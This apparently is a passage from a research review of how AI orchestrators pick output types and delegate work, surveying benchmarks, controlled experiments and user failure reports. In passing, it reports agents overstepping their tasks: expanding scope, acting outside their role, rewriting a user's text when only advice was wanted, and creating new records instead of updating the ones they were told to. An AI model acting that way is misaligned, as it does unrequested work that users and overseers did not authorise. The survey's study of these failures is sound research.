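The test set contains nearly equal numbers of text and image requests. Always answering in text would score about 48%, so accuracy is easier to interpret here than in the IBM test. Ordinary chat is less balanced, because most people probably want text most of the time. If 95 of 100 users wanted text and five wanted a picture, the early DialogGen, at its third-round error rate, would produce about 33 unwanted pictures along with the five wanted ones. The final version would still produce four or five unwanted pictures, nearly as many as the wanted ones.

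Without extra training, Qwen-VL scored almost 100% when users sent an image and wanted text, mostly because it refused to answer and the measure counted any text, including a refusal, as correct. The final DialogGen was trained on about 4,500 conversations produced in the same way as the test, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with their style.

Before testing, the researchers used a language model to remove requests whose apparent output type did not match the label. This filter is a sensible way to clean a benchmark, but it is also the biggest limitation for studying ambiguity, because it removes requests that two readers might interpret differently.

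*IMUG-Bench* (2026) similarly requires the model to work out from the conversation whether each turn calls for text or an image. Under its instructions, the model must treat every text turn as a multiple-choice question and reply only with the letters of the correct options. A list of options is a strong clue that the answer should be text, and real users rarely provide one.

### Five output types

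*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, extended the test to text, images, audio, video and documents. Some of its 893 prompts call for two or three types at once. For the first 500 or so, the prompt writers had to make the right type clear without naming it, so they avoided wording such as "give me a video with". Some later prompts do name the type, such as a request for detailed instructions in a text file.

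The main score reported is the Modality Presence Score, an F1 score calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If someone wants a recipe and a video and gets only the recipe, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The score doesn't measure the quality of the output, and extra text never lowers it, since text often accompanies a picture or a file.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Prompts it could not take in |
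|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 99.8 | 33.8 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 99.4 | 25.4 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 99.7 | 23.6 | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 100 | 15.1 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 100 | 14.5 | 37.0% |

Most of the low recall reflects limits on what the models could do rather than failures to choose the right type. The researchers tested them through APIs, with no tools attached. Only GPT-5.4 could make images, and none could make audio or video. A link to an existing video counted as a video, so some models scored above zero on types they couldn't produce. Prompts with attachments that a model couldn't accept also counted as failures.

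The near-perfect precision is equally limited evidence about over-triggering. A model with no image tool can't send an unwanted image, and although GPT-5.4 could, its 99.8% precision suggests that it rarely did on these prompts. But the writers deliberately made the prompts clear, and over-triggering is more likely when a request is vague.

In a second experiment, which was closer to orchestration, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash three tools, for making images, audio and video. The tools had identical, uninformative descriptions, so the models could tell them apart only by name. The replies included 71% of the expected output types, up from about a quarter in the first experiment. This confirms that many of the earlier failures came from missing tools.

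Given the same 893 prompts and the same tools, the models differed greatly in their default behaviour, asking for a tool on between 189 and 502 prompts. The experiment does not show which models used the tools too much, because human judges assessed only the output types on each prompt's list, and an unwanted video did not affect the result. The researchers designed the experiment to check their method of grading content, and they warn against using it to rank models.

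The labels are less certain than the scores suggest. In one prompt, a user asks for an omelette recipe and adds, "can you talk me through the steps as I go?" The expected output is audio, which is a natural reading for someone standing at a stove, but another user might be happy with written steps. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable users may disagree about which output types are acceptable.

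### A model that starts drawing by itself

In the tests so far, a model either calls a separate image generator or produces images as one of its built-in abilities. Some newer models generate both text and images within one network, and they need a trigger to switch from text to images. In BAGEL, an open model of this kind, ordinary code normally starts image generation after the model has reasoned in text about the picture. The code has no option for another output type, so the user gets an image every time.

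Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, trained BAGEL to start image generation itself by writing a special marker after its reasoning. Image generation still starts at the same point as when the code triggered it, but the model can now leave the marker out and answer in text, so the output type is no longer fixed.

The researchers counted how often the trained model wrote the marker on four image-generation benchmarks. Every prompt in them called for an image.

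| Benchmark | Kind of prompt | Model started an image |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Short descriptions of objects | 99.8% |
| DPG-Bench | Long, dense descriptions | 88.2% |
| OneIG-Bench | Mixed, including knowledge and reasoning | 40.7% |
| WISE | Prompts that need world knowledge | 33.2% |

When the model did not start an image, it usually answered or described the prompt in text. It never started an image on OneIG-Bench's 225 knowledge and reasoning prompts. The WISE figure is low even though, when a prompt produced no image, the researchers retried it with "Generate" in front.

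Chen and colleagues note that the marker was much less common when prompts read as questions or long descriptions. This is probably partly because many training examples were short captions, such as "A dog lying down to the right of some socks", and the model may have learned to draw when a prompt looks like a caption. The form of the request also had too much influence on the output type in IBM's keyword router, which erred in the other direction by treating "Show me" as a sign that the user wanted a chart.

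A developer could easily miss this problem because the evaluation always had a picture to grade. Whenever the model failed to start an image, code started one instead. Image quality on GenEval was about the same whether the model started the image (0.801) or the code did (0.797 to 0.810). However, GenEval was the benchmark where the model almost always drew, so this comparison doesn't cover prompts where it didn't.

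The figures come from one trained version of one model, not the version behind the paper's main results. They also count only failures to produce an image. No prompt called for text, so a model that answered every prompt with an image would have scored 100%. Measuring over-triggering, where a model produces an image when it shouldn't, would also require requests that should not produce one.

### Who decides what the right answer is

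Labels can also come from what people do. For *MMDialog*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected 1.08 million conversations from social media and defined a task in which a model predicts whether the next part of a reply is text or an image, or whether the reply is finished. The correct answer is whatever the person posted. No researcher or program has to guess what someone would want, but the label records the sender's choice, and the reader might have preferred something else. The researchers also built the collection around posts with images, and its conversations average 2.59 images in 4.56 turns. A model trained on them would probably send far more images than most users of a chat assistant want.

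Whatever the source of the labels, using only one per request hides disagreement between users. In the earlier sales example, half of the users who type the request want text and 30% want a chart. A test with one label for that request would probably use "text". A router that always chose text would then score 100% on it, although half of the users would get the wrong type of output. If each user labelled their own request, the same router would score 50%.

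A test could allow for this by asking several people independently what they would want and keeping all their answers. A text reply to the sales request would then score 50% and a chart 30%. These scores would separate a router's mistakes from the ambiguity of the requests. The survey by Luera and colleagues collected similar answers, though not to score a router.

Of the labelled tests here, the Modality Maturity Index involved the most human checking. At least two of its authors reviewed every prompt, but they settled disagreements by discussion and kept one answer. The people who later wrote the grading criteria questioned some of the labels, and the team changed about 30 of them, roughly 3% of the prompts. The prompt writers had tried to make the right output type obvious, so people probably disagree more often about ordinary requests.

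## Experiments that vary the request or the delegation

A labelled test can show that a router errs on a certain kind of request, but those requests may differ from the rest in several ways, so the cause may be unclear. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, changing how clear the user's request was, how clear the delegated instruction was, or whether the model delegated at all. Most of them fixed the output type in advance, so only the content of the answer could be wrong.

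### An unclear instruction in a chain of steps

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model handles an unclear instruction partway through a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous step's result. The team altered the prompts to create one of five failures, ran each failure 30 times and checked the final number. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

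| Failure | Final answer right (arithmetic) | Final answer right (loan) | Cascade radius (arithmetic) | Cascade radius (loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the ambiguous delegation runs, the model had to infer which operation to perform. In an invented example, "combine 12 and 4" could mean 16 or 48. Sonnet reached the right final answer in 9 of the 30 runs. In the arithmetic version, it always recovered from a broken tool because it could do the calculation itself. It did not recover from any of the three failures in the last row.

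The cascade radius is the average number of later stages that an error corrupts, which in this chain was at most two. A radius of 1.40 is what results if 70% of runs corrupt both later stages and 30% corrupt neither (0.7 × 2 = 1.40), though it could also mean that some errors corrupt only one. The loan version fits the same pattern (0.6 × 2 = 1.20). Apparently, once the model had misread the instruction, nothing later in the chain corrected it. As chains grew from three to seven stages, the radius for ambiguous delegation rose from 0.7 to 3.7 but stayed at roughly 63–74% of the maximum, so longer chains did more damage mainly because they had more stages to corrupt.

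With only 30 runs, the success rate of 0.30 has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.47, which includes the loan result of 0.40. The difference is 12 successes against 9, which chance could easily produce, so it is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the business roles helped the model infer the operation. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 0.30 from one of 0.40 would take about 360 runs of each version. That would have been affordable, since the model calls for the whole project cost about $4.

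The same caution applies to differences between models. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 10% of the runs with an ambiguous instruction, Haiku 4.5 in 20%, and Sonnet in 33% when the team reran it. The data do support the broader conclusion that an ambiguous instruction is harder to recover from than a broken tool but easier than the other three failures.

In another experiment, the team gave the model the correct result from the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong, and it recovered from 67% of failures other than tool errors. With permission alone, it recovered from only 8%, about the same as with no help.

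The benchmark also has a routing test of 26 tasks, each labelled with one of four ways to handle it, such as calling a tool or running code. Ten tasks had clear descriptions but missing or misleading tags. A router that relied on the tags got all ten wrong. Sonnet got all ten right, as did a simple program that compared the words of each description with a standard description of each option. However, none of the 26 tasks was vague, and the four options were ways to handle a task rather than types of output.

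In the main experiment, every answer was a number, so an ambiguous instruction could produce a wrong number but not the wrong type of output. The researchers also wrote the ambiguous instructions themselves, so the experiment tests what happens after an unclear delegation, not whether vague user requests cause one.

### When a model has to delegate

Stojanovska and colleagues tested the effect of delegation itself, using questions that each asked for one or more separate facts. The facts were books' publication years, Nobel laureates' ages, countries' GDP growth rates and products' launch years. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) answered the questions in four setups.

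With no tools, a model answered from memory. As a single agent, it searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator split the question into parts and sent them to executors, each a fresh copy of the same model with web search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer parts from memory. In both kinds of delegation, the orchestrator saw the executors' final answers but not their searches.

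Some questions were about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends, and others were about later facts. The table gives average accuracy across the models and datasets.

| Setup | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

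On average, forced delegation made no difference for older facts, but for recent ones it was nine points worse than letting the same model search for itself. Results differed widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on 2025 GDP figures fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation, while Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests.

Delegation changed several things at once, so the nine points do not measure the effect of bad briefs alone. Another likely cause is that the orchestrator could not detect when a search had failed. When a website refused access, single agents got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Orchestrators also sometimes overruled correct answers. One executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected this because it conflicted with its own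 date of 2022.

### Details the user never gave

The book questions come closest to an underspecified request. Stojanovska and colleagues give the example of a request for "the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles. The wording doesn't identify the titles as books, so the orchestrator has to work out what kind of thing each one is.

This explains how GPT-5 mistook the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* for a song. Its training data ended in September 2024, too early to include the novel, but did cover a song with the same title. The executor received only the brief about the song, which was clear and had a correct answer, so it had no reason to search for a book. The orchestrator got back a plausible year, without any search results that might have revealed the mistake.

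A single agent can make the same wrong guess in its first search, but it sees the results and can try again. When Claude added a medium (book, song or film) for a recent title, the medium was wrong every time, whether or not Claude was delegating. It still got 90% of the recent books right as a single agent and 81% under forced delegation. The harm from a wrong detail depends on how often the model adds one and whether anything later corrects it.

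Details that the orchestrator adds can also help. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, 95% of the authors it added for older books were correct. Naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped one executor find the right book. But the orchestrator states details just as confidently when it is guessing.

Some developers deliberately ask for such additions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes a prompt for writing image descriptions, with the instruction to "fill in the most likely choice" for anything visually important that the user left out. This makes sense once the user has asked for an image, because an image generator has to draw something. But when an orchestrator fills in the output type this way, it makes the decision most likely to disappoint the user.

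Specialists seem unlikely to catch many of these mistakes. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing buildings, specialists followed the orchestrator's plan in 82.7% of 2,650 test cases. They departed from it more often when they were more capable models than the orchestrator.

### Two attempts at a fix

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the prompts. The first was an instruction not to repeat a search in different words. The share of repeated searches fell slightly for Qwen, from 19.4% to 17.7%, but rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%.

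The other change was an instruction for executors to report any web page they couldn't open, so that the orchestrator would know about failed searches. On recent GDP questions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation. Each gain closed about a sixth of the gap to the single agent's 0.89. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62.

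Neither change addressed the details that orchestrators add to briefs. The researchers argue that a simple ban on assumptions could backfire by removing helpful details along with harmful ones. They did not test a ban, and a narrower rule, such as passing on the user's own words alongside any guess, might work better.

All the executors returned short factual answers. A brief about the wrong work led an executor to return the wrong year, which is an error in content rather than output type.

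### Briefs for several specialists

An orchestrator that uses several specialists has to give each one the right instructions. *PerspectiveGap* tests this with 110 scenarios, each with 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, which might look useful to the orchestrator but doesn't help any specialist.

Each model sorted the pieces by role in one task and wrote the briefs in the other. A response passed only if every role received everything it needed and nothing else. For the written briefs, a program checked for distinctive phrases from each piece. The program agreed with human checkers on 99.4% of 716 examples, though it can mark down a good paraphrase.

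The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Sorting the information | Writing the briefs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Because a single mistake failed the whole scenario, the pass rates understate how well the models handled individual pieces of information. When sorting, GPT-5.5 gave roles 96% of the information they needed, and 96% of what it gave them was correct. It misplaced about 0.5 pieces per scenario, compared with an average of about 2.2 across all models. Claude Fable 5's lower score for writing suggests that a model can know which role needs which information and still lose track of it when writing the briefs.

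The mistakes most relevant to mis-delegation involve giving an agent instructions for the wrong file. In one group of scenarios, planning agents write PLAN.md and coding agents write SOLUTION.md. The handoff instructions for the two files are worded almost identically. Models often gave these instructions to agents that did not own the file, with leak rates of 23.7% and 26.6% for the two instructions, averaged over 27 models. In a variant with an extra role, the rates were only 0.7% and 7.6%, so the problem depends heavily on how the developer arranges the team.

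A planning agent that receives the instructions for SOLUTION.md might produce code when the system needs a plan, which would be the wrong type of output even though the orchestrator had sent the work to the right agent. *PerspectiveGap* scores only the briefs, and no specialist acted on them, so it is unknown whether they would have led to the wrong output. The scenarios also state clearly who owns each file, so vagueness did not cause these errors.

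More reasoning did not reliably raise pass rates. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% at medium reasoning effort but 53.3% at both low and high effort. Having three smaller models first list what each agent needed in a hidden scratchpad did not raise any of their pass rates. A worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points in ten two-role scenarios, but two other small models still passed none.

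### Clear and vague versions of the same request

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote several versions of the user's request for each of 48 office and computing tasks, keeping the task itself the same. In one task, the full request asks the agent to count the lines in a file and submit a single number. The ambiguous version reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the third version names the file without saying what to do with it. Five models ran every version with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools.

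| What the request said about the goal | Average completion | Completed at least once in three runs | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 77.0% | 85.2% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.9% | 41.1% | 11.3% |
| Missing | 13.8% | 25.8% | 3.6% |

This is strong evidence that an unclear goal stops agents from producing what the user wanted. Results also varied more between runs when the goal was ambiguous. About 30% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded on some runs and failed on others, compared with 17% when the goal was clear. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full information, but the lowest when averaged over all the kinds of missing or ambiguous information in the benchmark.

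An agent that stopped to ask a question received no reply and counted as not finishing, so the completion figures don't show how often agents did the wrong thing. Agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs where the goal was missing, but in only 13.2% of runs where it was ambiguous. They seem to have been more willing to guess when the request gave some indication of the goal.

For GLM-5.3 with the Codex harness only, Huang and colleagues also recorded calls to tools meant for a different goal. On the 27 tasks with suitable records, the share of runs with such a call rose from 4.9% with the full request to 72.8% with the ambiguous goal. This result comes closest to showing that a vague request can lead an orchestrator to the wrong specialist. However, 17 of the 59 runs that called one of these tools still completed the task, so some calls were probably harmless exploration. The share was also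 between 52% and 68% when the goal was clear but the request was vague about the data to use or the actions allowed, so ambiguity about the goal can't be the only explanation.

"A suitable summary" could be a number, a paragraph or a table, so at least one of the ambiguous requests left the output type open. The scoring checked only whether the agent had done the original task, including its required steps, so a run that returned a paragraph and a run that returned the wrong number would both fail. The agents also worked alone with tools and had no specialists to choose from.

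Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran a similar experiment on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They first studied what people leave out of their queries, using 176 cases in which researchers had added information after seeing the first answer. In 33% of these cases, the first query lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format. The team then removed such details from existing test questions.

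When the queries were vague, the agents' reports met the users' needs less well, but their citations were no less accurate. The agents also searched with fewer of the user's words and more terms from their own knowledge. This resembles GPT-5 filling in "song", though no second agent was involved here. The agents always produced a report, so vague queries made the content worse but didn't change the type of output, even when the missing detail was a preference about format.

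*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the clarity of instructions for managing computer systems while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the instructions were unclear about which one to change. This is again an error about the subject of the request, not the kind of result. *LHAW* (2026) removes information that an agent needs, and distinguishes the resulting requests from those with several valid readings. "Show me how sales went last quarter" has several valid readings, because each specialist could produce a complete answer to it.

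### The link that remains untested

No research team appears to have published a controlled experiment on whether leaving the output type unspecified makes an orchestrator return the wrong type more often. Such an experiment would need a clear and a vague version of each request, specialists that return different types of output, and a record of the output returned for each version.

In some experiments, tasks went to the wrong specialist for reasons other than a vague request. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used software to redirect tasks to the wrong agent, so the wording of the request made no difference. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), managing models sometimes failed to send an image or recording to a vision or audio specialist because they relied on an incorrect transcript that the researchers had placed beside it. The choice of specialist there depended on the type of input. The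 IBM test by Siddharth and colleagues had specialists with different output types, and its "Show me" requests went to the wrong one, but the test had no clearer versions of those requests for comparison.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people what they want, such as a chart of monthly sales, and then have them type the request as they normally would. The researchers would then know what output each vague request was meant to produce. They would test the orchestrator separately on the original request and on a version that names the output type, keeping the specialists and their descriptions the same. Repeating each test many times would separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

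## Failure logs and user reports from working systems

Researchers choose which failures to study in a controlled experiment, but people who build and use orchestrators also encounter failures nobody planned. Some of their accounts describe requests going to the wrong specialist and show how such errors arise in practice. These accounts are much less useful for estimating how often users get the wrong type of output.

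### Misrouted requests in a chemistry assistant

*A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists who study catalysts, built mainly at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A supervisor model passes each request to one of six specialists. To test it, the team had two language models write 20 requests for each specialist, then counted how often the supervisor chose the intended specialist.

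| Specialist | What it returns | Routed correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Summaries of publications with citations | 20 |
| Hypothesis generation | A hypothesis and a research plan | 19 |
| Data analysis | Written analysis and plots of uploaded data | 18 |
| Segmentation | Particle measurements and annotated images or videos | 18 |
| Uncertainty quantification | Ranked suggestions for experiments and maps of uncertainty | 18 |
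| Simulation | Predicted particle sizes over time | 15 |

The supervisor routed 108 of the 120 requests correctly (90%). The team examined the 12 errors and blamed most of them on ambiguous requests. One request was for "statistical analysis of particle sizes" based on "my tracking results". The supervisor sent it to the data analysis specialist, apparently because of the word "analysis", but the segmentation specialist handles particle tracking. IBM's keyword router made a similar mistake with "Show me". The supervisor is a language model, so replacing keyword rules with a model does not always prevent misrouting based on a single word.

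The team suspects that the word "job" in requests caused other errors by confusing the supervisor, because the simulation, segmentation and uncertainty specialists all run their calculations as batch jobs. If so, the requests may have been clear enough to a chemist, and the problem was that "job" applied to three specialists. The team did not test this by rewording the requests.

Acharya and colleagues also blame the supervisor's routing instructions. They do not name model variability as a cause. Repeating the 12 misrouted requests several times would have shown whether the supervisor routed them the same way each time.

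Some errors would still have given the user the right type of output. The data analysis and segmentation specialists can both return numbers and figures, so confusing them mainly risks using the wrong data. Sending a simulation request to the literature specialist would be a clearer case of mis-delegation.

The team also measured completion, counting a task as successful if the system returned an answer within ten minutes that was not empty or a refusal. By that standard 117 of the 120 tasks succeeded, including at least nine of the 12 misrouted requests. A developer who monitored only completion would have missed those errors.

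The 90% figure may not carry over to real requests. The models that wrote the test requests were given the specialists' instructions, so their wording probably matched the specialists better than a chemist's would. One request named OSTI, the database that the literature specialist searches. The team also identified which specialist handled each request by telling the system to name it in the reply, so the count is reliable only if the system named the right one.

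Four experts then tried the assistant on tasks from their own research, and it completed all but one. In that case, the supervisor failed to pass the task to the hypothesis specialist, but the specialist produced the desired result when the expert selected it by hand, so the routing was at fault. This is only one case, though, and vagueness may not have caused it, since each expert had written a detailed task description beforehand.

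The builders made one change that could affect routing, which was to have a language model write longer instructions for the specialists, including the limits of each one's tools. They report no comparison of routing before and after. They also expect routing to improve in ordinary use, where people can clarify or redirect a request, but the test had no user, so this is untested.

### When no specialist makes what the user wants

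Sometimes a user gets the wrong type of output because the system cannot produce the right one. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a company's internal assistant that turned employees' questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. After launch, its builders learned that people also wanted it to answer questions about data, explain code and repair broken queries. Better routing cannot help a user who wants an explanation if the system can only write queries.

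The builders responded by giving the assistant separate agents for writing queries, finding data and fixing queries, and another for everything else. A classifier now chooses between them. Employees can get more kinds of help, but the classifier can choose the wrong agent. When a query fails to run, the user sees a button that starts the query-fixing agent directly, so the classifier does not have to interpret a request.

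In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) found many users asking a free chat assistant for things it could not make. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could not run code, and could send only text. They studied its public logs from April 2023 to May 2024, using language models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 conversations involving Python, and reviewed 754 by hand. In 450 of these, the user seemed to expect an ability that the assistant lacked, and in 62 the user asked for something other than text, such as a picture, a plot, a song or a PowerPoint file.

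The assistant typically replied that it could not produce the item, and often supplied Python code to draw it. One user asked for a picture of a bell curve, received plotting code and objected, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window". Another asked five times for graphs of stock prices. A user learning about pendulums received several broken image links, then asked for a program to draw a pendulum instead.

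The person who wanted a bell curve asked for a picture and got code. There was no better specialist to choose, as with the histograms that IBM's chart agent could not draw, so this only looks like mis-delegation. The user needed an assistant that could draw, or a plain statement of the assistant's limits before they asked.

A wrong output type is also hard to recognise from logs. O'Brien and colleagues excluded requests such as "make plot" if the user was working on a program and accepting code throughout, because they could not tell whether the user wanted a picture or more code. The 62 conversations therefore leave out many of the ambiguous requests that matter most for mis-delegation.

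### Where a failure log would record the wrong output type

Researchers who study large numbers of failures sort them into categories. If no category covers the wrong type of output, they put those cases in other categories or leave them out of the count.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* categorizes delegation failures in a simulated company with 11 specialist agents in six departments. Each agent has a limited set of tools and must ask other agents to do whatever falls outside its role. The failures arose on their own as the agents worked through 300 tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues planted unclear instructions in their experiment. The best model completed 62% of the tasks.

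The benchmark describes examples of three kinds of delegation failure in detail but gives no figures for how common each kind was. In one task, a human resources agent never asked the responsible colleague to send the emails and arrange the meeting. In others, an agent requested a knowledge-base article without supplying the text, or asked a tester to edit a file in a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that did not exist yet.

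None of the three kinds covers sending work to the wrong colleague, although the benchmark lists choosing the right one first among the requirements for a good handover. One reason may be that some instructions name the colleague, for example by telling the agent to ask the HR specialist to update a case. The scoring could also hide the error. The models that judge each run compare the agents' actions with a reference solution and note any missing handovers. If an agent asked the wrong colleague, the expected handover would be missing, so the agent could look as if it had never delegated.

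Some runs ended with the right type of output but the wrong content. Agents that could not find an incident record they had to update created a new record instead. A developer agent that should have copied database code from a shared document delivered a file containing only a placeholder comment.

*CoAct-1* (2025) lists ambiguous queries, meaning requests that are vague or leave out critical information, as one cause of its system's errors. The system's orchestrator can give a task to a Programmer, which writes code, or to a GUI Operator, which works through the computer's graphical interface. In the paper's example, a user wanted the code editor VS Code to keep the cursor in the debug console while debugging. The orchestrator passed the task to the Programmer, which changed the setting for one workspace instead of the whole editor.

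The Programmer misread the scope of the request, but it was a suitable specialist and a changed setting was the right kind of result. The category covers ambiguous requests regardless of what went wrong as a result, so it would group this case with an unwanted slide deck. The builders also had the orchestrator check results itself and compare the two specialists' work. These checks can catch a setting that did not change, but they are less likely to catch one that changed in the wrong place, because the orchestrator may have misread the request in the same way.

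The TRAIL taxonomy comes closer to covering mis-delegation. *EDGE* (2026), which traces failures in multi-agent systems to the errors that caused them, uses TRAIL's category for tool selection errors, where an agent "used the wrong tool". *EDGE* also records the name of the wrong tool and a hint about the correct one. The category would include calling an image generator for someone who wanted a chart, but it would also include choosing the wrong one of two search tools, which would not change the output type. Identifying these errors also requires knowing which tool was correct, and the log alone would not show that for a request like "Show me how sales went last quarter".

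For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints instead of system logs. They collected 163,487 posts made in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and built a taxonomy called MANDATE with 23 categories of failure. A language model then found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of the posts. No category is for the wrong type of output, but several cover similar failures.

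| MANDATE category | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Breaks an explicit instruction about how to do the work | 13.0% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Planning failure | Makes a plan that departs from the task, for example by reframing the goal | 1.8% |
| Role boundary violation | Acts outside the role it was given | 0.8% |
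| Unsanctioned delegation | Creates unneeded sub-agents or gives them too much access | 0.6% |

An unwanted slide deck could count as scope expansion if it came with the right answer, or as a planning failure if it replaced the right answer. In one report under role boundary violation, a user wanted recommendations about a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting it. This is close to mis-delegation, but the category also covers agents that change files when they should only be planning, so the 0.8% is not an estimate of wrong output types.

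The study was also likely to miss such complaints. Mittal and colleagues studied how agents behave during a task, so they excluded general dissatisfaction with the agents' output. Their eight communities focus on programming, building agents, running models locally and Anthropic's Claude. None is a general forum for ChatGPT or Gemini, where someone who received an unwanted picture would be more likely to complain. The lack of a category for these complaints is therefore weak evidence that the failure is rare.

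### Decisions that users leave open

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a study of chart-making, shows what can happen when users do not specify what they want. In the study, 20 people with no training in data visualization each used ChatGPT to complete three tasks. The tasks used data about films or cars and described a goal, such as showing an investor which film genres perform better. Participants could ask for whatever they liked.

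The researchers divided the 60 sessions into two groups by how much the participant took charge. In 23 sessions the participant left most decisions to ChatGPT, never specifying a chart's design or questioning the output. In the other 37 the participant specified a design, questioned the output, or did both. ChatGPT was more than twice as likely in the first group to analyse the data inconsistently, such as by using a sum in one case and an average or a median in another (0.324 times per response against 0.136).

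These choices can reverse the trend a chart shows. Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings over time, but the trends ran in opposite directions because one chart used the yearly average and the other the yearly total. Both charts can be correct. If studios make 10 films at $50 million each in one year and 40 at $30 million each in a later year, the average budget falls from $50 million to $30 million, while the total rises from $500 million to $1.2 billion.

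Both participants got a chart, so the output type was right, but ChatGPT filled a gap they probably did not know they had left, and filled it differently each time. An orchestrator that has to guess the output type could be inconsistent in the same way. However, the participants wrote different prompts, so it is unclear whether wording or chance led to the different results. Lee and colleagues also warn that the difference between the two groups is an association and may not result from how much control the participants took.

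Participants who took more control did not reliably get better charts. Sessions in which participants specified or questioned more had 1.59 design flaws per chart, against 1.33 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All the unusable charts came from the sessions with more user control. Participants sometimes gave instructions that could not work, such as giving each of 700 items its own colour. Naming an output type takes less expertise than designing a chart, so these results are not strong evidence against asking users whether they want a chart at all.

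Lee and colleagues then gave the opening prompt from each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each product's default settings. The counts in the table are out of 60 responses.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual result | Static charts | Static charts, usually several at once | Interactive dashboards |
| Responses that described specific facts in the data | 6 | 56 | 46 |
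| Responses that suggested further steps | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical wait | Under 10 seconds | Under 10 seconds | About 150 seconds |

The same requests therefore produced different kinds of artefact and different amounts of explanation in different products. Some of this variation arose because only Claude had built-in support for interactive dashboards. The comparison also cannot measure how much each product varies from run to run, because it includes only one response per prompt from each.

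Nobody asked the participants which result they would have preferred, so we can't tell from the study which product chose wrongly. In one film task, participants were told that they were "building a dashboard", and 16 of the 60 opening prompts were copied from the task descriptions. A dashboard may have been the more literal answer to some of them. Someone who wanted one quick chart would have waited two and a half minutes on average for a dashboard, and in some cases more than nine.

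### Why reports cannot give a rate

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), an interviewee described an agent that took "spreadsheet" to mean a survey or questionnaire and produced a survey, which was "completely different from what I wanted". This first-hand account is enough to show that an agent can produce the wrong type of output, although the cause was a misunderstood word rather than a request that left the type open.

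Complaints alone are not enough to calculate how often this happens, because that also requires the number of requests that went well. About 2.7% of the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected described a failure, but this is not the failure rate per task, since some posts describe several failures and most successful tasks never lead to a post. The language model that searched the posts had a precision of 0.95 but a recall of 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

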